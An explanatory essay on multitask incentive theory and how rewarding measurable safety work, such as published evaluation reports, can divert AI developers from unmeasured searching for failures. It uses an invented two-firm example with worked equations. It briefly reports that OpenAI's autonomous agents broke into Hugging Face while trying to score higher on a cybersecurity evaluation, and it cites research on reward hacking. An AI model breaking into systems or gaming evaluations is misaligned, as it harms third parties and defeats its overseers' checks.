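# Rewarding measurable safety work in agreements among AI developers: what multitask incentive theory implies

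## Incentives, measurement and safety pacts

Multitask incentive theory is the part of economics that studies people and firms with several duties, only some of which can be measured. Its central result is that strongly rewarding the measurable duties can leave the party offering the reward worse off, because effort shifts away from the other duties. This result began to matter to AI companies in 2026, when they were discussing how to bind one another to safety measures and had to consider which safety work an agreement should reward or require.

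Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, sign such an agreement. They draw up a list of safety evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Each firm receives $1 million from the other for every evaluation report it publishes. Alder employs 100 safety researchers. Before the agreement, 30 of them ran tests and wrote reports, each producing one report a year, while the other 70 looked for failures that no test yet covers. Those 70 read logs of odd behaviour, tried new attacks and followed hunches, most of which turned out to be wrong.

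Alder can now earn $1 million by moving one person from searching to reporting. If it moves 30 people, it publishes 60 reports instead of 30, and Birch sees that Alder's published safety work has doubled. Birch cannot see that the search for unknown failures has lost 30 of its 70 people, and it has the same incentive to move its own. If both firms publish 60 reports, the payments cancel out. Whether anyone is safer depends on what the 30 people would have found if they had kept searching, and on where the extra testers came from. If Alder had hired 30 new people to write reports instead of moving searchers, the agreement would have led to more testing without reducing the search.

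### The basic terms

Alder and Birch have made a *safety pact*, an agreement in which AI developers bind themselves to one another on safety, whether or not a court can enforce it. Economists would describe their relationship as one between a *principal*, the party that wants work done, and an *agent*, the party that does it. In a Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Bengt Holmström gave the examples of a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. In each pair, the principal sees some result of the work but not the effort behind it. When Birch wants Alder to look hard for dangerous failures, Birch is the principal and Alder is the agent. The roles swap for Birch's own safety work. The agent in a safety pact is therefore a company, not one of the self-directed AI programs that engineers also call agents.

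A *contract* is a rule, fixed before the agent acts, that ties what the agent receives to what happens afterwards. Holmström's example is burglary insurance with a deductible, which gives customers a reason to take precautions because they bear the first part of any loss. The rule of $1 million per report is also a contract, even if no court would enforce it, as long as both firms expect the money to be paid. In Holmström's formal version, a workable contract must make the effort the principal wants the agent's own best choice, and the agent must expect at least as much from signing as it could get elsewhere. Developers will therefore not join a voluntary pact if they expect to lose more from it than they gain.

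What a contract can reward depends on what is *verifiable*, meaning that someone can prove it to an outside party that must rule on it. A homeowner may watch a decorator skimp on the preparation, yet have little to show a small-claims court except the number of rooms painted. Likewise, Birch's engineers might gather from conference gossip that Alder's search has become lax but have no way to prove it, although anyone can count the reports.

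Outsiders may become able to verify more of what developers do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. He called this the key step for making commitments verifiable and cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Evaluators inside Alder could report that 30 people had changed jobs, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the remaining 40 were searching imaginatively.

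Outsiders can verify and reward the performance of a *measured duty* but not of an *unmeasured duty*. The standard illustration comes from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which founded the theory. Some school reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, and opponents replied that teachers would then stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Alder's reports resemble the test scores. They are a *safety proxy*, a verifiable quantity or document that stands in for safety. Rewarding them reduces unmeasured searching, an effect called *diversion*.

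The amount of diversion depends partly on *reward strength*, which is how much the agent gains for one more unit of measured performance. Holmström and Milgrom contrast a freelance writer, who may earn by the word, with a staff reporter on the same publication, who draws a salary and earns nothing extra for a longer article. Alder's net receipts are $1 million times the difference between its reports and Birch's. Its reward strength is always $1 million, even in a year when both publish 60 reports and its net receipts are zero, because one more report would still bring in $1 million. At $10,000 a report, the pact would offer a *low-powered* incentive, hardly enough to justify moving a researcher. A flat yearly payment for belonging to the pact would have a reward strength of zero.

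Holmström concluded from 25 years of work that firms should usually avoid high-powered incentives for their own staff and sometimes drop pay for performance altogether. As a warning, he cites the American bank Wells Fargo in his lecture, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. However, his advice is about employers and their employees, and competing companies have a different relationship.

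The main alternative to a reward is a *fixed obligation*, a duty set at a stated level with nothing to gain from going further. It can be a floor, like a law that makes landlords fit a smoke alarm on every storey, or a cap, like a speed limit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models AI regulation as a floor on what developers invest in safety. If Alder and Birch each promised at least 30 reports a year, neither would gain anything from a thirty-first. A fixed obligation still differs from a flat payment, because a firm that falls short loses something. A firm just below the required level therefore has a strong incentive to reach it, but none to exceed it.

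### What rivals can offer one another

Employers reward employees mostly with pay and promotion. Competing developers have no shared payroll, so the invented pact between Alder and Birch uses the simplest substitute, money. Developers could also fund a common pool that pays out according to performance, or fine each other for lapses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows how money can reward safety without any pact. In its model, a provider sells access to an AI system to other businesses, which bear costs when the system is unsafe. These businesses will pay higher fees for a safer system, so the provider invests in safety to earn them. A regulator who wants more investment than this can use audits and fines, or subsidies. Audits and fines need no extra public money, but they cut profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but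 somebody has to fund them. Members of a pact would face much the same choice, but with their own money.

*Market access* is a reward when customers, cloud companies or government buyers agree to deal only with developers that meet the pact's standard. This reward can be very valuable, but it depends on third parties who have not signed the pact.

A *shared seal or rating* works more loosely, like a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Amodei describes something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice once a few had done so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. The evidence is one chief executive's recollection, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible.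 Because recruits and journalists can respond only to practices they can see, developers already have some reward for visible safety work, and a pact that rewards published reports adds to it.

*Lighter inspection* means that auditors visit a developer with a good record less often, for example once a year instead of every month. Tax authorities can treat taxpayers with clean records the same way. A drawback of this reward is that the other members learn less about the developer's unmeasured work while relying more on its measured record.

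Developers can also practice *reciprocal restraint*, in which one slows down because the others do. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, quotes a market-leading AI company that expects to slow or temporarily pause development if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A rival's restraint is probably the most valuable thing a developer can get from such an agreement. Amodei gave a rough sense of its value when Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

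Cash payments between developers look small beside a competitor's restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. For a developer spending on that scale, a payment of $1 million per report would matter little, but a competitor holding back for six weeks would matter a lot. A pact that made a rival's restraint depend on the number of reports published would therefore offer a very strong reward for a proxy for safety.

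### The 2026 calls to pace AI development

These questions became practical in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's autonomous AI programs broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast afterwards that the company might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would be better off cooperating, but each does better for itself by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

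In the same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of them, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research could push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

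Amodei's September essay proposed a plan and argued that it was urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a more capable group of programs with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. The plan began with embedded evaluators, continued with common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and ended with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams and could publish findings without the company's editorial control. Coordination among companies was legally harder. Amodei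 expected some forms to need government support, and an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages joint safety work.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to an industry policing itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection also applies to the choice of measures, because companies that write their own pact choose which safety proxies to count, and each has a reason to prefer those on which it already does well.

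On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page voluntary accord, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Under the accord, developers of the most advanced models are to run internal controls, keep an internal team that checks those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. These duties are fixed minimums, and the accord does not reward a company for exceeding them. An outsider could fairly easily verify that a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not how searching the auditor's questions are.

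On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the shared measure would be how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These are most of the terms of a contract.

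On the same day, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the field. Outsiders can collect and count risk assessments and test results, but legislators who adopted the outline would still have to decide how much should depend on them.

### The AI model as agent

Researchers also apply the theory to AI models themselves, treating the developer as the principal, the model as the agent and the training signal as the reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove under stated assumptions that a trained model will put too little effort into any quality that its evaluators do not score. They rely on the fact that a developer can often compute which qualities a model will neglect from the program that scores its outputs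 in training. Parties to a safety pact lack this advantage, since Birch has no comparable view of what drives decisions inside Alder.

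## The two-task model and why the best reward can be zero

Birch cannot observe what drives Alder's decisions, so it has to predict how Alder will respond to a payment for reports. Holmström and Milgrom built a model for this kind of problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work. The pact applies in both directions, but the logic is the same in each, so we can treat Birch as the principal and Alder as the agent. The model specifies what the agent does, what the principal can verify, what the principal pays and what the work costs the agent. We can then use calculus to find the best reward strength.

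### Efforts, a signal and a payment

Alder chooses how much effort m to put into reporting, the measured duty, and how much effort u to put into searching, the unmeasured one. Effort can mean hours, staff or money. Together the two efforts give Birch a benefit B(m, u) and cost Alder C(m, u). Nobody can verify the benefit, because an accident that Alder's search prevented leaves no trace.

Birch can verify only a signal, x:

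x = m + noise

The noise is everything other than effort that changes the number of reports, such as a test that breaks or a model that happens to be easy to evaluate. It averages zero, and its variance, a standard measure of spread, is s². Searching produces no usable signal, which Holmström and Milgrom treat as an extreme case of noise, with infinite variance.

Birch pays Alder f + a·x, where f is a flat sum and a is the reward strength. In the invented pact, f is zero and a is $1 million per report.

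There are both practical and theoretical reasons to use a payment that rises in a straight line. In the simplest models, where the agent chooses effort once, the best payment is usually a complicated curve. But Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture why complicated schemes often work badly in practice. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of a monthly target, or has already reached it, may push sales into the next month to get a head start. With a plain commission, the next sale earns the same amount whatever has happened before. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear payment is exactly optimal for an agent who adjusts effort continuously while watching results build up, provided that the noise is normally distributed and the agent's attitude to risk does not change with wealth.

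*Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) starts from different assumptions. The principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent and wants the contract with the best guaranteed payoff. The best contract that does not randomise payments is again linear, even if the principal observes several outcomes.

Holmström and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay periods of a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in which results accumulate from steady effort. That description fits a yearly count of reports well, but not a prize for avoiding one rare catastrophe.

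### Joint surplus

Noise makes Alder's income uncertain, which is a burden if Alder dislikes risk. Economists express the burden through the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that the agent would find exactly as good as the uncertain one. For Alder it is:

f + a·m − C(m, u) − ½·r·a²·s²

The first two terms are the payment Alder expects, and the third is the cost of its work. The last is the risk premium, in which r measures how much Alder dislikes risk and a²·s² is the variance of its payment. Suppose Alder expects $30 million from the pact with a standard deviation of $5 million, and r is 0.02 per million dollars. The risk premium is ½ × 0.02 × 25, or $0.25 million, so Alder would accept a guaranteed $29.75 million instead. Doubling the reward strength, a, would quadruple the premium, which is proportional to a².

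Birch does not mind risk in the model, and it expects B(m, u) − a·m − f. When we add the two sides together, the payments cancel out and leave the *joint surplus*:

B(m, u) − C(m, u) − ½·r·a²·s²

The flat sum f affects only how the parties divide this total, so they can agree on the reward strength that maximizes the total and then bargain over f. Because the total covers only the two parties, harm to the public counts only to the extent that Birch cares about it.

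### How Alder responds

Alder takes the reward as given and adds effort on each duty until one more unit is no longer worth its cost. Write C1 for the cost of one more unit of reporting and C2 for the cost of one more unit of searching. Alder then settles where:

C1 = a

C2 = 0

Each unit of reporting earns Alder a, so it keeps reporting until the next unit would cost a. Searching earns nothing, so Alder stops when the next unit would have a positive cost. Alder still searches if it has its own reasons to, because the first units then have a negative cost, meaning that Alder would rather do them than not.

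Whether a reward for reports affects searching depends on C12, the amount by which one more unit of reporting raises the cost of one more unit of searching. If the two duties need the same few experts, C12 is positive, which is called effort substitution. When Alder writes one more unit of reports, its last unit of searching costs C12 more than it is worth to Alder. Each unit of searching it cuts lowers the marginal cost of searching by C22, so it cuts C12/C22 units to bring the marginal cost back to what searching is worth. This ratio is the rate of diversion, the amount of searching Alder gives up for each extra unit of reporting. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, also finds that a stronger reward always raises the measured effort, and lowers the unmeasured effort whenever the two are substitutes.

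Birch wants the value of a that makes the joint surplus largest, given these responses. Holmström and Milgrom give the solution as their equation (7), which they apply to the teachers paid by test scores:

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

B1 and B2 are the benefits to Birch of one more unit of reporting and of searching, respectively. The top line is the benefit of an extra unit of reporting minus the benefit of the searching it displaces. If a unit of reporting displaces half a unit of searching, an extra unit of reporting is worth B1 minus half of B2 to Birch.

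The denominator accounts for risk. C11 is how quickly the marginal cost of reporting rises, and C11 − C12²/C22 is how much the reward has to rise to get one more unit of reporting, once Alder has adjusted its searching as well. When this number is large, Alder hardly responds to the reward, so Birch has to put a lot of risk on Alder to get a little more work. Greater noise and a stronger dislike of risk also increase the denominator and so lower the best reward.

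If the duties do not compete, C12 is zero and the formula reduces to B1/(1 + r·s²·C11). This is the usual result for an agent with a single duty, where the reward is less than the full value of the work only because of the risk to the agent.

Interactions matter directly only when they change Alder's costs. Interactions in the benefit to Birch have no separate term. Reports may be worth more to Birch when Alder also searches well, which would change B1 and B2. But Alder would respond to the payment in the same way, because Alder does not receive B.

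### A worked example

Suppose that Alder's costs, in millions of dollars, are:

C = ½(m² + u²) + ½mu − (m + u)

The squared terms make each additional unit of either duty cost more than the last. The term ½mu makes an additional unit of one duty cost more as Alder does more of the other, so C12 is ½, while C11 and C22 are both 1. The last term, −(m + u), represents Alder's own wish to do both duties, perhaps to avoid a scandal or to keep researchers who care about the work. For now, the model has no noise.

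Alder's two conditions become m + ½u − 1 = a and u + ½m − 1 = 0. Solving them gives m = ⅔ + 4a/3 and u = ⅔ − 2a/3, so a stronger reward removes one unit of searching for every two units of reporting it adds. The table shows the results for three reward strengths, with a unit of reporting worth 1 to Birch and a unit of searching worth either 1 or 2.

| Reward strength | Reporting (m) | Searching (u) | Joint surplus if searching is worth 1 | Joint surplus if searching is worth 2 |
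|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A reward of 1 pays Alder the full value of each report, which would be ideal if reporting were its only duty. But Alder also has a duty to search, and at this reward it stops searching. When the two duties are worth the same, this leaves the parties no better off than with no reward, and equation (7) gives a best reward of 1 − 1 × ½ = 0.5. When searching is worth twice as much as reporting, the best reward is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

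When searching is worth 2, the reward of 1 cuts the joint surplus by a quarter. An outsider who saw only the reports would still judge the reward a great success in both cases, because reporting triples. Even a count of safety staff would look good, because Alder's total effort rises by half, from 1.33 to 2.00.

Even when a zero reward is the best available, it may leave the parties far from what they could achieve with better measurement. If Birch could verify both duties and pay the full value of each, the surplus would be 2.67 when they are worth the same and 4.67 when searching is worth twice as much. In the second case, Alder would write as many reports as it does unpaid (0.67) but search four times as much. The problem with the zero-reward pact is that Alder searches too little, and paying for reports would make it search even less.

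Adding noise lowers the best reward if it was above zero. With r·s² = 1, the best reward when the duties are worth the same falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. When searching is worth 2, the best reward stays at zero because noise affects only the denominator.

Even a mediocre measure of searching would let Birch pay more for reports than it could with no measure. Holmström points out that a principal can encourage a hard-to-measure duty by paying for whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for the duty that competes with it. Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, gives formulas for the case in which one duty is perfectly measurable and the other is not. Suppose that both duties are worth 1, that Birch can count reports exactly, and that it obtains a noisy grade for Alder's searching with r·s² = 1. The best rewards are then 0.5 for searching and 0.75 for reporting. If the grade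 is four times as noisy (r·s² = 4), they fall to 0.2 and 0.6. As the noise grows without limit, the reward for searching approaches zero and the reward for reporting approaches 0.5, its level when Birch cannot measure searching at all.

### Negative rewards and complementary duties

The top line of equation (7) is negative when the searching that a report displaces is worth more than the report. In the example, this happens when a unit of searching is worth more than 2. If it is worth 3, the best reward is −0.5, so Birch should charge Alder half a million dollars per unit of reporting. Alder would then stop reporting and raise its searching from 0.67 to 1, and the joint surplus would grow from 3.33 to 3.50.

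Few people would sign a safety pact that fined developers for publishing evaluations, and Alder could easily escape the fine by continuing to test without publishing the reports. Holmström and Milgrom use this possibility to explain why zero rewards could be common. When the agent can always freely lower its measured performance, a negative reward achieves nothing, and zero is the best the principal can do. In the example, zero would then be the best reward whenever the value of searching is 2 or more, instead of only at exactly 2, even though Birch can count the reports perfectly and wants more of them.

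C12 can also be negative. Suppose that writing an evaluation leaves behind software and logs that make searching easier, so that the term in Alder's costs becomes −½mu and the duties are complements. When both are worth 1 and there is no noise, the best reward is 1 + ½, or 1.5, which is more than a report is worth in itself. Birch pays the extra ½ because each additional unit of reporting leads Alder to do half a unit more searching. At this reward Alder does 4 units of reporting and 3 of searching, compared with 2 of each with no reward, and the surplus rises from 6 to 7.5.

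A pact might therefore offer strong rewards for testing that helps a search, such as building shared tools for examining models, and weak rewards for testing that only takes staff away from it. An outsider would find it hard to tell in advance which kind a given evaluation is. Alder's engineers would know, but Alder would have a reason to describe every report as the helpful kind.

Contracts between oil companies and petrol stations offer some evidence that these interactions matter. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to Holmström's Nobel Prize, describes Slade's 1996 study of these contracts. Some stations also repaired cars, which took attention away from selling petrol. Others ran a convenience store, which helped petrol sales because shoppers also filled up. Slade found that petrol contracts depended more on sales when a station's side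 business was more of a substitute for selling petrol.

This is consistent with equation (7), in which substitution weakens the best reward, because the two principals have different worries. The oil company worried that a station would put too much effort into repairs, so it wanted petrol to compete for the station's attention. In equation (7) the principal worries about too little effort on the competing duty. Alder also has an activity like the station's repairs, because its researchers could be building products, which earn far more than any safety pact is likely to pay. A reward for testing could draw people from product teams, which would leave the search alone, or from the search itself. Holmström concludes that anyone designing incentives should consider everything the agent does, and Birch would need to know about Alder's whole workforce to predict the effect of its payment.

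### The home contractor

Equation (7) allows a reward of zero, but usually only for particular values or when the agent can hide its output. In Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1, the best reward is zero for a much wider range of values. They start by asking why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner. Commercial construction contracts often include one.

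In their model, a contractor divides time between a measured duty, such as finishing promptly, and an unmeasured one, such as courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The model differs from the earlier example in two ways. First, apart from pay, the contractor cares only about total time worked, so an hour spent on one duty is a perfect substitute for an hour spent on the other. Second, a job done without care is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly it is done. The contractor will work up to some number of hours T without a bonus, because work is pleasant, or at least not unpleasant, up to that point.

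Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof compares three kinds of contract.

With a fixed wage, the contractor works T hours. The contractor doesn't mind which duty the hours go to, and so will accept whatever split the homeowner chooses. The homeowner picks the best mixture, which includes some care, and the job is worth something.

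If the contract adds a bonus for promptness, however small, the contractor spends all the time hurrying, because an hour of hurrying earns the bonus while an hour of care earns nothing extra and is just as hard. The job is then worth nothing. The contractor also works more than T hours, and the extra hours are a burden. Both effects make the total lower than with the fixed wage.

Last, suppose the homeowner charges the contractor for promptness. The contractor then spends no time on it and works fewer than T hours, all of them on care. A fixed wage could have gotten the homeowner T hours of care, which would have been worth more and no more burdensome to the contractor. Spending some of those hours on promptness would probably have been better still. So this contract is also worse than the fixed wage.

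Holmström and Milgrom infer that commercial buyers can offer a bonus for speed because commercial work is more standardised, which makes its quality easier to specify and check. Whether to reward speed therefore depends on how well quality can be measured. They similarly note that factory employers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. They acknowledge that homeowners may also leave out speed bonuses because they often change their minds about the design, and each change would undermine a clause about the finishing date.

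The proposition is an extreme version of the problem between Alder and Birch. In the worked example, a small reward diverted a little effort, and the first small reward was worth having when the two duties had equal value. With perfect substitutes, any reward, even a dollar per report, would move every searcher into reporting. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. Some of Alder's searchers would be quick to write reports and others would be bad at it, so they would move gradually as the reward rose. The proposition also assumes the agent will willingly divide its time as the principal wishes. A contractor on a fixed wage might do so, but a rival AI company has less reason to.

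### Work that the agent does unpaid

The fixed wage in Proposition 1 works only because the contractor would do a decent amount of work without a bonus. Otherwise, the homeowner would pay a flat fee and get nothing.

The best reward depends heavily on Alder's own wish to do the work, −(m + u). If we remove that term from the worked example, Alder neither reports nor searches without a reward, and the joint surplus is zero. With a reward of 1, it does one unit of reporting and no searching, and the surplus is 0.5. The best reward is 1 even if searching is worth a hundred times as much as reporting, because Alder would not search even without a reward for reports. Acemoglu states the general condition. If even the first unit of the unmeasured duty is costly to the agent, the agent will do none of it, and no reward for the measured duty will change this unless the duties are complements.

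Economists often object that incentive models wrongly assume that people dislike work. Holmström replies that this assumption is mostly harmless in a model with one duty, because an agent who enjoys work up to a point still needs a reason to go beyond it, and the calculation for the additional work is the same. With several duties the assumption matters a great deal, as Holmström and Milgrom note in a footnote, because a reward for the measured duty can reduce the unpaid work the agent does on the unmeasured one.

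The more a developer in a safety pact already cares about unmeasured safety work, the more damage a strong reward for reports could do. Alder had 70 people searching before the pact, so it had a lot to lose. A developer with no such people would lose nothing by pursuing the payments, and would produce some reports it would not otherwise have written. A single reward strength for all members is therefore likely to be too high for the careful developers or too low for the careless ones. A pact's drafters might offer different rates, but then a careful developer would earn less per report than a careless one, which seems unfair and hard to negotiate.

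By the same reasoning, a flat payment is risky when the drafters do not know how much unpaid work to expect. If a developer searches only because its competitors would otherwise embarrass it, and the pact removes that pressure, it may search less even though the reward for reports is zero.

### When the unmeasured duty is essential

Proposition 1 also needs the unmeasured duty to be essential. If it is merely useful, a reward that destroys it can still be worthwhile.

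Suppose that Alder's cost is ½T² − T, where T is its total effort on reporting and searching. With no reward, Alder does one unit of effort and lets Birch choose how to use it. Reporting is worth 1 per unit and searching is worth 1.2, so Birch asks for searching, and the joint surplus is 1.7. With a reward of 1 per unit of reporting, Alder doubles its effort but stops searching, and the surplus rises to 2. Birch is better off because the additional work more than makes up for losing the more valuable duty. A fixed payment is better only if searching is worth more than 1.5 per unit.

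Whether searching for unknown failures is essential depends on what could go wrong. Evaluating known hazards is useful even if nobody looks for new ones. For example, a developer makes the world a bit safer if it tests whether its model will help with a cyberattack and fixes what it finds. In this sense search is not strictly essential, so Proposition 1's result that the best reward is exactly zero does not apply.

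But one undetected failure could be bad enough to cancel out everything the reports achieved. Holmström makes a similar point about the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration was easy to measure. It was much harder to monitor whether staff were strictly following safety rules, and a short delay in repairing a backup system could look like a minimal risk. Holmström thinks this pressure was likely one of several causes of the accident. If neglecting the search could allow an accident on that scale, the search is close enough to essential for the proposition to be a useful warning.

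### Why risk aversion is not necessary

Textbook explanations of weak incentives usually start from an agent who dislikes risk. That explanation is not very convincing for AI developers, which routinely make enormous and uncertain investments. If Alder does not mind risk, r is zero and the bottom line of equation (7) becomes 1. The best reward is then simply:

a = B1 − B2·C12/C22

The best reward can still be small, zero or negative. The worked example had no noise and so no risk, yet its best reward was half the value of a report in one case and zero in the other. The reward stays low because Birch has one payment to influence two efforts, and increasing one effort reduces the other.

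Incentives are easy to design for an agent who has one duty and does not mind risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the standard solution, a franchise contract, in which the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything that the work produces. The agent then bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, so it makes the right choices without supervision. In a safety pact, Alder would pay Birch a fee and receive the full value of its own safety work. Holmström and Milgrom note that this is impossible when nobody can verify that value. If Alder and Birch could verify it, they would not need to pay for reports.

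Holmström and Milgrom themselves raise the objection about large agents in a footnote about independent sales companies. They answer that a similar cost can arise for an agent indifferent to risk if the measure is an imperfect guide to what the principal wants. George Baker modelled this possibility separately.

A developer that does not mind risk would accept payment based on a very noisy measure of its searching, as long as the measure was right on average. Birch could then reward both duties at full value. The bigger difficulty in the pact is therefore not noise but that Birch may have no verifiable measure of searching at all.

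For large developers, then, the best reward depends mainly on estimates of how much an additional report is worth compared with additional searching, and how much searching a developer gives up to produce the report. In the original story, each additional report displaced a year of one person's searching, so Birch should offer a reward only if a report is worth more than that year. If Alder had hired half of its additional testers from outside, each report would have displaced only half a year of searching, and a moderate reward could have been worthwhile even if a year of searching was worth somewhat more than a report.

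## Noise, distortion and gaming in safety proxies

The two-task model assumes that Alder's count of reports accurately reflects its testing, apart from some luck. Suppose that Alder publishes 40 reports in a year when Birch expected 30. Alder may have been lucky, because several AI models were easy to evaluate. It may have tested more, but only for hazards that everyone already understood, since those reports are quick to write and count as much as any others. Or it may have done no additional testing and split ten long reports into twenty short ones.

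Luck of this kind is *noise*. Choosing the quick reports is a result of *distortion*, the mismatch between what raises a measure and what raises the thing it stands for. Splitting reports is *gaming*, which means raising a measure by actions that add nothing to what it stands for. Birch sees 40 reports in all three cases but should respond differently to each. More data reduces noise, and measuring the neglected work reduces distortion, but to address gaming, someone needs to check how Alder produced the number.

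Some employers seem to distinguish between noise, distortion and gaming when they reward performance. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007) studied how car dealerships reward their managers, and compared measures by risk, distortion and ease of manipulation. Dealerships put the most weight on the measures with the fewest of these faults. They used several bonuses to balance a manager's duties, and deterred manipulation with rewards decided afterwards, such as promotion or more autonomy.

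### The best reward for an imperfect measure

Feltham and Xie (1994) and George Baker (1992, 2002) worked out how much a principal can achieve with a distorted measure. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, sets out the common form of the model. Alder can take any number of actions, in amounts e1, e2 and so on. An amount e of any action costs ½e², whatever else Alder does.

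Two lists of numbers describe the rest. The list f (no longer the flat payment of the two-task model) gives the value to Birch of one more unit of each action. The list g gives the amount by which one more unit of each action raises the measure. With a reward strength of a, a unit of the first action earns Alder a·g1. Alder therefore keeps going until the next unit would cost that much, which happens at e1 = a·g1, and does the same for every other action. Without noise, the joint surplus is then:

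a·(f·g) − ½·a²·|g|²

Here f·g means multiplying each number in f by its partner in g and adding up the results, and |g|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in g. The surplus is largest when the reward strength is:

a = (f·g) / |g|²

At this reward, the surplus is (f·g)² / (2|g|²). If Birch could verify every action, Alder would choose e1 = f1, e2 = f2 and so on, and the surplus would be |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible surplus that the measure lets the parties reach:

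(f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ

If we draw f and g as arrows from the same point, θ is the angle between them. A stronger reward on this measure makes Alder go further in the direction of g but can't turn Alder towards f. The parties achieve everything possible if the arrows point the same way, and the measure is useless if they are at right angles. The length of g doesn't matter, because Birch can double the payment if each unit of work adds only half as much to the count.

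Suppose Alder has two equally valuable duties, reporting and searching, so f = (1, 1). Only reporting raises the count, so g = (1, 0). The best reward is 1, the full value of a report. Alder then does one unit of reporting and no searching, and the parties get half of the possible surplus.

Suppose Alder can also game the count, for example by splitting reports, which has no value but raises the count as much as honest reporting does. The lists become f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The best reward falls to 0.5, and the parties achieve only a quarter of the possible surplus. Alder does half a unit of reporting and half a unit of splitting, so the measured total is 1, as before. If Birch did not know about the splitting and kept the reward at 1, the measured total would double to 2 and the surplus would fall to zero, because the cost of the splitting would cancel the net gain from the reports.

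The best reward in the first case is high, whereas it could be zero in the two-task model. Nobody in Baker's model does the unmeasured work unpaid, so Birch would do no searching without a reward, and a payment for reports has none to displace. Even if Birch did search unpaid, the payment would not reduce it, because effort on one duty doesn't make the other harder.

Budde shows that the simple angle is misleading when the duties interact, and that the relevant angle is the one between the effort the reward produces and the effort that would be best. If reporting makes searching easier, as in the complementary version of Alder's costs but without any unpaid work, a payment for reports also produces some searching. Rewarding the same count then achieves three quarters of the possible surplus instead of half. A pact's drafters therefore cannot judge a proxy by its content alone, and need some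 idea of how the work behind it is organised.

### What the developer knows and the measure leaves out

In Baker's 1992 version, distortion comes from the agent's private knowledge. Suppose that testing half of Alder's models produces two units of safety per unit of effort, while testing the other half produces none. Alder's engineers can tell which is which, but reports on both kinds count the same. The best reward is 1, and Alder tests both kinds equally. The parties get half of the possible surplus, because Alder has no reason to use what it knows.

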